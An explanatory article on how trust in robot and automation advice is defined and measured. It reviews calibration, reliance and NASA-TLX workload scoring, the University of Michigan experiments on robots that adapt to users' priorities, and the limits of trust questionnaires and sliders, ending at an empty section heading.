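# Trust in robot recommendations: how it is measured and how it relates to reliance, workload and perceived performance

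## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean when a robot gives advice?

Trust in automation is a research topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. The field uses "automation" broadly. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, applies the word to any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, so it includes autopilots and factory controllers as well as robots. Some of this research studies robots or programs that recommend an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Researchers ask what makes people trust such advice, whether people act on the advice they trust, and whether the person and the machine perform better together as a result.

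In a simple example, a small robot scouts a row of buildings ahead of a rescue worker. After each building, it recommends putting on a protective suit if it has detected a gas leak, or going in without one if it hasn't. Putting on the suit takes time, but going in unprotected when there is a leak can harm the worker's health. The worker makes the final decision. The robot's reliability, meaning the probability that its recommendation is correct, is 80%.

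### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human or a machine. The worker is uncertain because they cannot see inside the building, and vulnerable because an undetected leak would injure them. If they could easily check for a leak with a gas meter at the door, they would have little need for trust. The field has never settled on one definition, but this one is generally accepted, according to Patton's doctoral dissertation in psychology, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023).

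Reliance is the worker's behavior in response to a recommendation, such as putting on the suit when the robot recommends it or leaving it in the bag when the robot recommends going in without it. The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations on which the person chose the recommended action. A worker who follows 70 of 100 recommendations has an acceptance rate of 70%, whatever they think of the robot.

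Researchers have not always kept the two apart. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and others have used the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See sort these definitions with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which each step feeds the next:

- Beliefs come from experience and information. The worker has seen the robot get most buildings right.
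- An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs, with feeling in it. The worker expects the robot to help. This is where Lee and See place trust.
- An intention follows from the attitude. The worker means to follow the next recommendation.
- Behaviour follows from the intention, if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often stop people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others who find that switching it on isn't worth the effort. The rescue worker might believe the robot's warning and still run in without the suit because someone inside is shouting. A worker who has little trust in the robot may also follow its advice because they have no better information. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Many studies nonetheless treat reliance as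 a measure of trust, which Patton criticises after finding only a weak average correlation between the two.

Trust can rest on different kinds of information, which Lee and See group as performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A worker might trust the robot because it found the last five leaks, because they understand its gas sensor, or because they know its makers built it for this kind of mission. In Lee and See's account, trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, and trust based on reliable performance alone is more easily broken than trust that also draws on an understanding of motives.

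### Compliance and reliance in research on alarms

In research on alarms, "reliance" has a second, narrower meaning. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means accepting the absence of an alert as an all-clear. If the scouting robot sounded a buzzer for gas and otherwise stayed silent, a worker who put on the suit at the buzzer would be complying, and one who walked in unprotected after silence would be relying. Patton uses "dependence" for both, and for the use of automation that gives no alerts, such as a self-driving car. Outside alarm research, "reliance" usually has the same broad meaning as Patton's "dependence".

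The distinction matters because a robot's alerts and all-clears can differ greatly in accuracy even when a single figure describes its reliability. Suppose 30 buildings in 100 have a leak, and the robot correctly identifies 80% of the leaking buildings and 80% of the safe ones. It then gives 24 correct alerts and 14 false ones, so 63% of its alerts are right. It also gives 56 correct all-clears and misses 6 leaks, so 90% of its all-clears are right. If only 5 buildings in 100 leak, the same robot gives 4 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so about one alert in six is right.

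A worker might reasonably come to doubt the buzzer when it sounds but still trust its silence. Patton reports from experiments that false alarms make people respond to alerts more slowly or not at all, while missed dangers make them less willing to accept silence. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason for neglecting it, and observed that designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the danger is.

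### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability. Below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, put both axes on a scale from 0 to 1. The scouting robot has a capability of 0.8, so a worker whose trust is 0.95 overtrusts it, and one whose trust is 0.5 undertrusts it. Trust of 0.8 would be too high for a robot that was right 60% of the time. This assumes that a point on a trust scale can be read as a probability, but a person marking the scale may not have meant it as one.

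Poorly calibrated trust can lead to misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, or disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

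A person's trust can match robots' reliability on average and still be too coarse to be useful. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust separates better automation from worse. If a worker rates their trust at 0.75 for a robot that is right 60% of the time and 0.8 for one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. "Specificity" is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If a robot's gas sensor works well in dry rooms and badly in steam, a worker with specific trust would trust its readings in the office but doubt them in the laundry.

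A person can have calibrated trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time and still accept all of its advice. If a worker has no other information and both kinds of error are equally bad, accepting every recommendation gives the right choice in 80 buildings out of 100. Accepting 80 recommendations at random and doing the opposite of the other 20 gives 68 right choices on average, 64 from the accepted recommendations and 4 from the rejected ones. Some people behave this way, which psychologists call probability matching. More often, Patton reports, people underestimate the automation. They use an aid that is right 80% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time, but their use does not match either figure.

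### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two workers can trust the same robot differently before it has scouted anything. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, which culture and age help to shape. Situational trust depends on the task and its risks, and on the person's mood and self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system, including how well it has performed and what kinds of mistake it has made.

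A trust rating reflects all of these. Before the first building, it can reflect only disposition, situation and what the worker has heard about the robot. By the fiftieth, it should depend much more on the robot's record. Lee and See make a similar point about trust between people, that a general tendency to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on.

A trusting disposition is also different from overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that sorted people by a questionnaire on their general complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. If trusting people were simply careless, one would expect the high scorers to have caught fewer. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting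 their trust to the machine they are using.

### Workload and performance

Workload also has no agreed definition. Patton uses a common one, the mental resources a task requires relative to those the person has available. Task load is only what the task demands. Scouting twenty buildings an hour is the same task load for a novice and a veteran, but the novice's workload is probably higher. A second duty, such as answering a radio, raises the workload without changing the scouting task.

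Results are a poor guide to workload while a person still has capacity to spare, because performance stays near its ceiling until the demand passes what Patton, following earlier authors, calls the red line. Researchers therefore ask people directly. Their usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA traces to Sandra Hart's work at its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It remains the default way to ask how hard a task was, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). It has six ratings:

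| Rating | What the person judges | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | Low to high |
| Time demand | How much pressure came from the pace | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
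| Effort | How hard they had to work to reach that level of performance | Low to high |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | Low to high |

The manual that NASA issued with the first computer version explains the scoring. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six factors, the person also picks the factor that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. Suppose a worker rates mental demand 70 (weight 5), time demand 60 (weight 4), effort 50 (weight 3), performance 30 (weight 2), frustration 40 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The score is 840 divided by 15, or 56, whereas a plain average of the six ratings would be about 43.

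The performance rating records perceived performance, which is how well the person thinks they did. Team performance is the measured outcome of the person and the robot together, such as the number of buildings searched without injury. The two can differ. For example, a worker who skipped the suit in a building with a leak and happened not to breathe the gas may remember making a good decision. Perceived performance is also one of the six components of the workload score. Its scale runs from good to poor, so a worker who thinks the mission went badly will usually get a higher workload score for that reason alone. Any correlation between the overall score and answers to a separate question about how well the mission went therefore comes partly from this overlap.

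### Origins of the field

Wong and colleagues date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how people might calibrate their reliance on decision aids. In the experiments that followed, people ran simulated industrial plants and could leave a process to automatic controllers or control it by hand. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even when the plant's output didn't suffer. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

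These studies shaped the field, but some were very small. Patton lists six participants for Muir and Moray's results and eighteen for an early paper by Lee and Moray. At least one finding has also failed to replicate. Muir and Moray described trust as growing first from faith in the machine and only later from its dependability and predictability, but faith was not the best predictor of trust when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021). In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley widened the subject from trust to the ways automation goes wrong in use, and gave the terms "misuse" and "disuse" their present meanings. Lee and See then linked those failures to poorly calibrated trust.

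### From trust to acceptance, workload and performance

If trust guides reliance, people who report more trust in a robot should accept more of its advice. In Muir and Moray's work, operators used the automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. A rescue worker's reliance may follow trust less closely if they already have a strong view about a building or have no time to think.

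The direction of the link between workload and reliance is unclear. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it, which should free attention and reduce their workload. But Patton suggests that people under heavy workload may rely on automation to keep up, whether or not they trust it, in which case workload drives reliance.

How trust affects team performance depends on how accurate the person is alone. If a robot judges 80 buildings in 100 correctly, a worker who would get 65 right without help gains 15 by accepting all of its advice, but a worker who would get 90 right loses 10. More trust could therefore raise or lower the team's score, and either worker might think the mission had gone well.

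## What happens in an experiment on trust in a robot's recommendations?

In a series of experiments at the University of Michigan, people search a simulated town while a robot advises them at each building. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes two of these experiments, which tested 54 students and measured trust, acceptance, workload, perceived performance and team performance in the same missions. The researchers wanted to know whether people trust a robot more, and do better with it, when it adopts their priorities, which is called value alignment. "Values" here means only how much a person cares about avoiding injury compared with saving time. A rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises would face a similar trade-off, since some patients will accept more pain for a faster recovery.

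### From the drone's scan to the trust rating

Each participant played a soldier searching 40 buildings for armed gunmen in a video-game town. A drone scanned the buildings, and a robotic armoured vehicle could protect the soldier on the way in. A third machine, a program that the researchers call the intelligent agent or simply the robot, recommended whether to use the vehicle. One trial went like this:

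1. The drone scanned the next building and reported the chance that a gunman was inside, for example 70%.
2. The screen showed that figure, the average time a search takes with and without the vehicle, and the robot's recommendation.
3. The participant pressed a key to send for the vehicle or to go in without it.
4. If the participant sent for the vehicle, it took about 15 seconds to arrive and prevented any injury. If they went in without it, they lost no time, but a gunman inside cost the soldier 5 points of health.
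5. After leaving the building, the participant set a slider between 0 and 100, in steps of 2, to show how much they trusted the robot's recommendations.

The slider screen repeated the drone's estimate, the recommendation, the participant's choice, whether there had been a gunman and how long the search took. The mission clock stopped while this screen was displayed, so participants could rate carefully without losing mission time.

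In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), participants had 25 minutes for the mission, and 23 of the 40 buildings held a gunman. A participant who never sent for the vehicle would therefore have lost 115 points of health, while one who always sent for it would have lost none but waited for about 10 of the 25 minutes.

The robot combined the drone's scan with a background estimate of how likely a threat was at each building. Participants didn't have that estimate, which gave them a reason to listen to the robot. But they could also see the drone's figure and decide for themselves.

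The researchers had made that easier on purpose. In an earlier version of the task, the drone itself gave the recommendations. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) ran that version with 45 people and 100 houses each, and describe it in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. After participants' feedback, the team put more information on the screen and presented the drone and the recommending program as separate things. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that they wanted to separate detecting threats from recommending actions. Otherwise, a low rating could mean either that the participant thought the scanner was faulty or that they thought it was fine but the advice was too cautious.

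### Good advice depends on the person's priorities

A gas detector's recommendation is correct if it matches what is in the building. In the Michigan task, whether a recommendation is good also depends on who receives it. If there is a gunman inside, using the vehicle saves 5 points of health but takes 15 seconds, and people can reasonably disagree about whether health or time matters more.

The researchers handle this with a health weight, written *w*, between 0 and 1. The weight on time is whatever is left over, 1 − *w*. The reward for an action is then:

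reward = −(*w* × health cost) − ((1 − *w*) × time cost)

They count a recommendation as a success if, given what turned out to be inside, the recommended action gave the person at least as much reward as the other action would have. For someone who would rather lose 15 seconds than 5 points of health, and for someone with the opposite preference, this works out as follows:

| What was inside | Recommendation | Health matters more | Time matters more |
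|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman | Use the vehicle | Success | Failure |
| A gunman | Go in without it | Failure | Success |
| Nobody | Use the vehicle | Failure | Failure |
| Nobody | Go in without it | Success | Success |

This test relies on hindsight, so if the drone reports a 90% chance of a gunman, the robot recommends the vehicle and the building turns out to be empty, the recommendation counts as a failure even though most people would call it sensible. The researchers chose the test because they expected people's trust to depend on results. The robot uses these successes and failures to update its estimate of the person's trust.

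### How the robot works out a person's priorities

The robot cannot directly measure a participant's health weight, so it estimates the weight from their choices. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal that would explain someone's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given a goal and finds the actions that achieve it.

The robot starts with a probability for each possible health weight. After every choice, it calculates how likely a person with each weight would have been to make it, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that fit the choice well and lower the others. Its current estimate of the health weight is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability.

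In a simplified example, a participant's health weight is either 0.8 or 0.4, and the robot initially treats the two as equally likely. The drone reports a 70% chance of a gunman. The robot recommends going in without the vehicle, but the participant sends for it. An injury and a wait for the vehicle each carry a penalty of 10, as in the team's companion simulation. For a person with a health weight of 0.8, going in unprotected has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 10 × 0.7, or 5.6, and using the vehicle has a penalty of 0.2 × 10, or 2. For a person with a weight of 0.4, the two penalties are 2.8 and 6.

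The model assumes that people who decide for themselves usually, but not always, choose the action with the smaller loss, and that they do so more reliably when the difference in loss is large. With the simulation's settings, the first person would send for the vehicle 97% of the time and the second 4% of the time. The participant did send for it, so the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to 96%, and the robot's estimate of the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

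If the robot had recommended the vehicle and the participant had agreed, the estimate would have moved much less. A person who agrees may share the robot's assessment of the building or may simply trust the robot. If the participant's trust is 0.5, the probability of the 0.8 weight rises only to 66% and the estimate to 0.66. So under this model, the robot learns most about people when they reject its advice.

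### The three strategies

Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot:

- The non-learner had a fixed health weight and treated the participant as having the same one.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weight and used it to judge whether its advice had succeeded and to predict their trust and behaviour. It still chose its recommendations by its own fixed weight.
- The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weight in the same way, and then used that weight to choose its recommendations.

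The researchers expected some difference between the first two, even though both use a fixed weight, because the robot also plans around how likely the person is to follow its advice. The non-adaptive learner should estimate that likelihood better.

Every participant did three 40-building missions, one with each version. The researchers chose this over giving each version to a different group because people's trust had changed in such different ways in the 2022 experiment. They rotated the order of the versions to balance out the effects of practice and fatigue. Participants knew the mission's two aims but not which version they were working with.

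The two experiments differed in the robot's starting point. In Experiment 1, with 30 students, the robot started from an estimate of how people, on average, weigh health against time. The team made this estimate by running the learning procedure on the data from 2022, and it favoured health. In Experiment 2, with 24 other students, the robot started with every weight equally likely. This starting point also set the fixed weights of the two versions that did not adapt, so those weights did not favour health.

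### What the researchers measured

Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their background, personality, decision-making style and general tendency to trust automation. Before each mission, they also moved a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. The measures taken during and after the missions were these:

- **Average trust**, the mean of the 40 slider ratings. The paper reports it on a scale from 0 to 1.
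- **End-of-mission trust**, the slider rating after the last building.
- **Number of agreements**, a count of the buildings where the participant chose the recommended action. Divided by 40, it gives the acceptance rate.
- **Trust questionnaire**, nine questions developed by Muir, each with its own slider from 0 to 100, answered after the mission.
- **Reliance intentions**, six items rated from 1 to 7 after the mission, on how willing the participant would be to rely on the robot.
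- **Workload**, five of the six NASA-TLX ratings, also taken after the mission. The researchers left out physical demand because the task involved so little of it.
- **Perceived performance**, which had no questionnaire of its own and came from the performance rating in the NASA-TLX.
- **Team performance**, calculated from the soldier's remaining health and the remaining mission time.

The team performance score weights the two percentages by the preference the participant stated before the mission. Suppose the soldier finishes with 60% of their health and 30% of the time left. If the participant put 70% of the weight on health, the score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30, or 51. If they put 30% on health, the same mission scores 39. This lets the researchers combine health and time, which have different units, but the score then measures success by each participant's own standard. It also relies on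 what participants said they wanted, which may not match the behavior the robot learned from.

### Results with and without a good starting estimate

The table gives the averages for both experiments. An asterisk marks a measure on which the three versions differed significantly.

| Measure | Exp. 1: non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive | Exp. 1: adaptive | Exp. 2: non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive | Exp. 2: adaptive |
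|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65* |
| End-of-mission trust (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64* |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6* |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6* |
| Reliance intentions (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7* | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6* |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1* |
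| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 1, adapting to the individual brought no measurable benefit. People trusted all three versions about equally and followed about 36 of 40 recommendations whichever version they used. Bhat and colleagues think the average estimate was already so close to these students' priorities that the adaptive version had almost nothing to correct. The participants came from the same university population as the people whose data produced the estimate.

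The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the non-learner, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive version harder to predict, and people like to be able to predict a teammate. The result may also be due to chance. If there were no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result among seven independent measures would be about 30% at the usual 5% level. These measures aren't independent, so that figure is rough, but one significant result out of seven is weak evidence for the predictability explanation.

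The results of Experiment 2 were very different. The adaptive version produced higher average trust than the non-learner (0.65 versus 0.42) and more agreements (35.6 versus 28.2). Trust in the two fixed versions ended at 0.33 and 0.35, below its average for the mission, which suggests that participants lost trust in them during the mission. The non-adaptive learner, which learned about the participant but didn't act on what it learned, had results close to the non-learner's on every measure.

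The workload score was 38.2 with the non-learner and 31.1 with the adaptive version. The versions differed in the ratings for perceived performance, effort and frustration, but not in those for mental demand or time pressure. Participants thought they had performed better with the adaptive version than with either of the others, and they were less frustrated. Perceived performance is one of the five ratings in the workload score, so part of the difference in workload comes from the difference in perceived performance and is not a separate finding.

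The team performance score rose from 45.9 to 51.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores varied so much between people, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, that an experiment with 24 participants could easily have missed a real gain of that size. The result therefore doesn't show whether adaptation affected the score. The University of Michigan announced in *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) that trust and team performance both improve when the robot adapts. The experiments support the claim about trust for a robot that starts without a good estimate, but they don't establish the claim about team performance.

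The two experiments can be compared only loosely because their participants were different people. Trust in the non-learner in Experiment 1, which never adjusted to anyone, averaged 0.73, higher than the 0.65 for the adaptive version in Experiment 2. Setting the robot sensibly from the start could apparently achieve most of what personal learning achieved in Experiment 2. Bhat and colleagues note that this might not hold for a more varied group of users, where one average would fit many people badly.

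Several papers report on Experiment 2, so counting them as replications would be a mistake. The 2024 paper on value alignment and trust gives the same averages for 24 students. In an interim report with 12 participants and the same flat starting point, Bhat and colleagues found higher trust and more agreements with the adaptive version, but those 12 are probably among the 24.

### Why trust could rise without a better score

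Following 7 more recommendations out of 40 did not noticeably change people's results. Bhat and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that this is because participants chose much the same actions in all three missions. The drone's figure usually gave them enough information to decide, whatever the robot recommended. The adaptive version learned what they tended to do and began to recommend it. On this account, the resulting agreement made them trust the robot more and find the work easier.

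If this is right, the number of agreements is a poor measure of reliance in this task. A participant could ignore the robot and send for the vehicle at 24 buildings because the drone's figure is high. If the robot recommends the vehicle at 12 of those 24 buildings and nowhere else, the two agree 28 times, at those 12 buildings and at the 16 where the participant goes in without the vehicle and the robot recommends the same. If the robot instead recommends the vehicle at 20 of the 24, they agree 36 times. These totals are close to the averages in Experiment 2, even though the participant did not rely on the robot in either case.

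The explanation fits the results, but the experiment was not designed to test it. One test would be to hide the drone's figure in some missions, so that participants had to use the robot's advice or guess. A robot with better advice should then produce better scores. Another would be to ask participants for their choice before showing them the recommendation and count how often they changed it.

Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, used a procedure of this second kind with a different task. Seventeen participants chose which of two words better described a set of images, heard the answers of two talking robot heads, and could then change their own. In separate rounds, one robot described pictures in terms of human experience, such as the value of having someone to care for you, while the other mentioned only visual features such as colours. Participants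 could tell which robot was more aware of human values, but their choices showed no clear preference for it. That robot showed its awareness in how it talked, not in the answers it recommended, whereas the Michigan robot never talked about values and simply recommended what the person was likely to want. Because the sample was very small, this is only a hint that the content of the advice matters more than a show of understanding.

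### When mismatched priorities cost trust

Before testing people, the Michigan team ran a simulation to see when a difference in priorities should matter. They gave simulated people and robots every combination of health weights and looked at trust at the end of the mission. The simulated people's trust responded to success and failure as real participants' trust had in the 2022 experiment. On average, 30% of buildings held a threat in one set of missions and 70% in the other.

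A cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot could end up trusting it very little, and so could a risk-taking person paired with a cautious robot. The loss of trust was much larger when threats were common. The table of successes and failures above helps to explain why. Suppose a robot always recommends going in without the vehicle, and the person cares more about health than time. If 30% of buildings hold a gunman, the advice turns out badly in 30% of buildings, and the person has little reason to notice that the robot's priorities differ from theirs. They have more reason to notice if 70% hold one, because the advice then turns out badly in 70% of buildings.

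The team also compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight was fixed at 0.5. The simulation gave an injury and a wait the same penalty, and a gunman's presence was never certain, so going in unprotected always scored better under the fixed robot's weighting. Simulated people with health weights below 0.5 also preferred to go in unprotected, so they trusted both robots about equally. Those with weights above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed robot as threats became more common, while the adaptive robot learned their preference and kept their trust.

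Trust was low in one combination where the priorities matched, when the person and the robot were both extremely averse to risk. The robot kept recommending the vehicle, which was the best choice given the information it had, but the person judged the recommendations by their outcomes. With a threat in 30% of buildings, always recommending the vehicle causes a needless delay in the other 70%, so the robot looks overcautious even to a very cautious person. Bhat and colleagues conclude that copying a person's priorities completely may not always be best, and suggest looking for a middle ground.

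The simulated people behaved according to the same model that the robot used to predict them, which real people may not do. In Experiment 2, adapting to participants did raise their trust in a town where 57.5% of buildings held a gunman, which supports one part of the simulation results. Neither experiment used a town with few threats, so the prediction that mismatched priorities matter little there has not been tested with people.

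Both the simulation and the experiments treat a person's priorities as fixed for the whole mission. In its account of the study, the University of Michigan points out that someone running out of time may start taking more risks. A robot that has learned a single weight from their early choices would then give advice that is too cautious. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, therefore used an online study to estimate how priorities shift with the state of the mission. They then found that a robot that follows those shifts did better on both trust and team performance than one that does not, but this comparison was again a simulation.

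## How well does a scale from no trust to full trust measure trust?

In the Michigan experiments, students rated their trust by moving a marker along a line, and average trust ranged from 0.42 for one robot to 0.73 for another. The meaning of these numbers depends on how the students understood the line. Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly, and most researchers ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

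*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the ways of measuring trust. It found 30 separate scales and many single questions, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025). Kohn and colleagues complained that researchers, especially those new to the field, tend to write their own questions without validating them (testing whether they measure what they are supposed to).

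### Four ways of asking

The trust slider is the simplest measure, but its labels describe only the two ends, so people decide for themselves what the points in between mean. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, labelled the left end "I don't trust it at all." and the right end "I trust it completely." They converted the marker's position to a number from 0 to 100. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an image-recognition program, and set the slider after each of 40 trials. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 30 people search for threats with the help of drones and rate their trust from 0, "(do) not trust at all", to 1, "trust completely".

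Muir's questionnaire, which the Michigan participants completed after each mission, has nine questions, each answered with a slider. Muir thought trust was made up of several qualities, such as predictability and dependability, and people judge these separately. Yang and colleagues used an eight-question version in 2021, so "Muir scores" in two papers may be based on different questions.

The most widely used questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". According to Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Jian and colleagues collected words to do with trust and had people rate how closely each word was related to trust or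 to distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly opposed, with a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who follow their instructions reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and combine all 12 answers into one score.

Schaefer designed a scale specifically for robots, with 40 items that all begin "What % of the time will this robot", according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024). Some items are about performance, such as functioning successfully or having errors, and others are about manner, such as being friendly or lifelike. A few make sense only for some robots. For example, a soldier could say how often a robot will know friend from foe, but a patient whose robot sets physiotherapy exercises could only guess.

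| Instrument | What people judge | Answers | When they usually answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust slider | How much they trust the system | A marker between no trust and full trust | After every trial or short session |
| Muir's questionnaire | Eight or nine questions about the system | A slider for each, 0 to 100 | After a mission |
| Jian scale | Seven statements of trust and five of distrust | 1 to 7 | After a mission or block of trials |
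| Schaefer's scale | How often the robot will behave in 40 ways | 0% to 100% | Before and after working with the robot |

The HRI Scale Database, where experts review scales used in human-robot interaction, checks each scale against 13 steps of good scale development. It rates the Jian scale at 46%. Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Schaefer's scale gets 31%, partly because the paper reports neither a test of the questionnaire's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) nor an analysis of how the items group together. Neither paper defines trust. Some newer scales do better, including one for industrial robots at 85%. A low rating means that the developers skipped steps or didn't report them, but according to the database, researchers need not avoid such a scale.

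Two scales with "trust" in the title may also measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues based on Lee and See's theory, and finds that they measure two distinct kinds of trust. A robot could therefore score well on one and badly on the other, and both results could be correct.

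### What a rating of 70 can mean

A rating of 70 on a slider from no trust to full trust doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks the robot is right 70% of the time, because the labels don't specify what the numbers between them mean. Suppose three rescue workers all believe, correctly, that their robot is right 80% of the time. One marks 80 because she treats the slider as a percentage. Another marks 95 because he intends to follow every recommendation. The third marks 55 because one wrong recommendation in five seems like a lot when a gas leak could kill her. Their ratings differ even though they share the same belief about the robot and none of them has misused the slider.

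Schaefer's items come closer to probabilities because they are about how often the robot does something. If a robot is right 80% of the time, a worker who answers 80 to "function successfully" is correct. The total score is harder to interpret. Suppose the same worker also gives the robot 90 for performing as instructed, 30 for being friendly and 10 for being lifelike. The four answers average 52.5, even though the worker judged the robot's success rate correctly.

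A rating of 70 may also mean different levels of trust for different people, because some avoid the ends of any scale while others use them freely. This matters less when each person rates several robots, as in the Michigan experiments, because researchers can then compare each person's ratings with one another. If one participant's rating drops from 80 to 60 and another's from 50 to 30, both have dropped 20 points, whatever 80 and 50 mean to them. Experiments in which each group sees only one robot need enough people for these differences to average out.

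A 20-point drop may not represent the same loss of trust everywhere on the scale. Kohn and colleagues describe ratings of this kind as ordinal, meaning that they rank levels of trust without fixing the distances between them. A drop from 100 to 80 might mean that a worker has started checking the robot's advice, while a drop from 50 to 30 might change very little. Averaging treats these distances as equal. If two people rate one robot 50 and 50 and another robot 20 and 78, the first robot has the higher average, 50 to 49. But if steps near the top of the scale stand for larger differences in trust than steps near the bottom, people could trust the second robot more on average. Unequal steps are less likely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 0.42 and 0.65 in the second Michigan experiment than a gap of one point.

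The ends of the scale also limit how much a rating can change. A participant at 96 can gain at most 4 points after a success but can lose up to 96 after a failure. This limit could account for part of any difference between the effects of successes and failures.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that answers to the Jian scale lean towards the positive end. The midpoint is therefore not neutral, and an average a little above 4 out of 7 is weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two systems on the same scale is safer than interpreting one score alone.

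It can also be unclear what the person is rating. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, distinguish trust in one specific situation from general trust built up over many situations, and complain that researchers mix up the two. A worker who marks 70 after the twelfth building could be rating the robot in general or its advice about that building. A slider labelled only "trust" allows either reading, and the worker may switch between them during a mission.

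### One dimension or two

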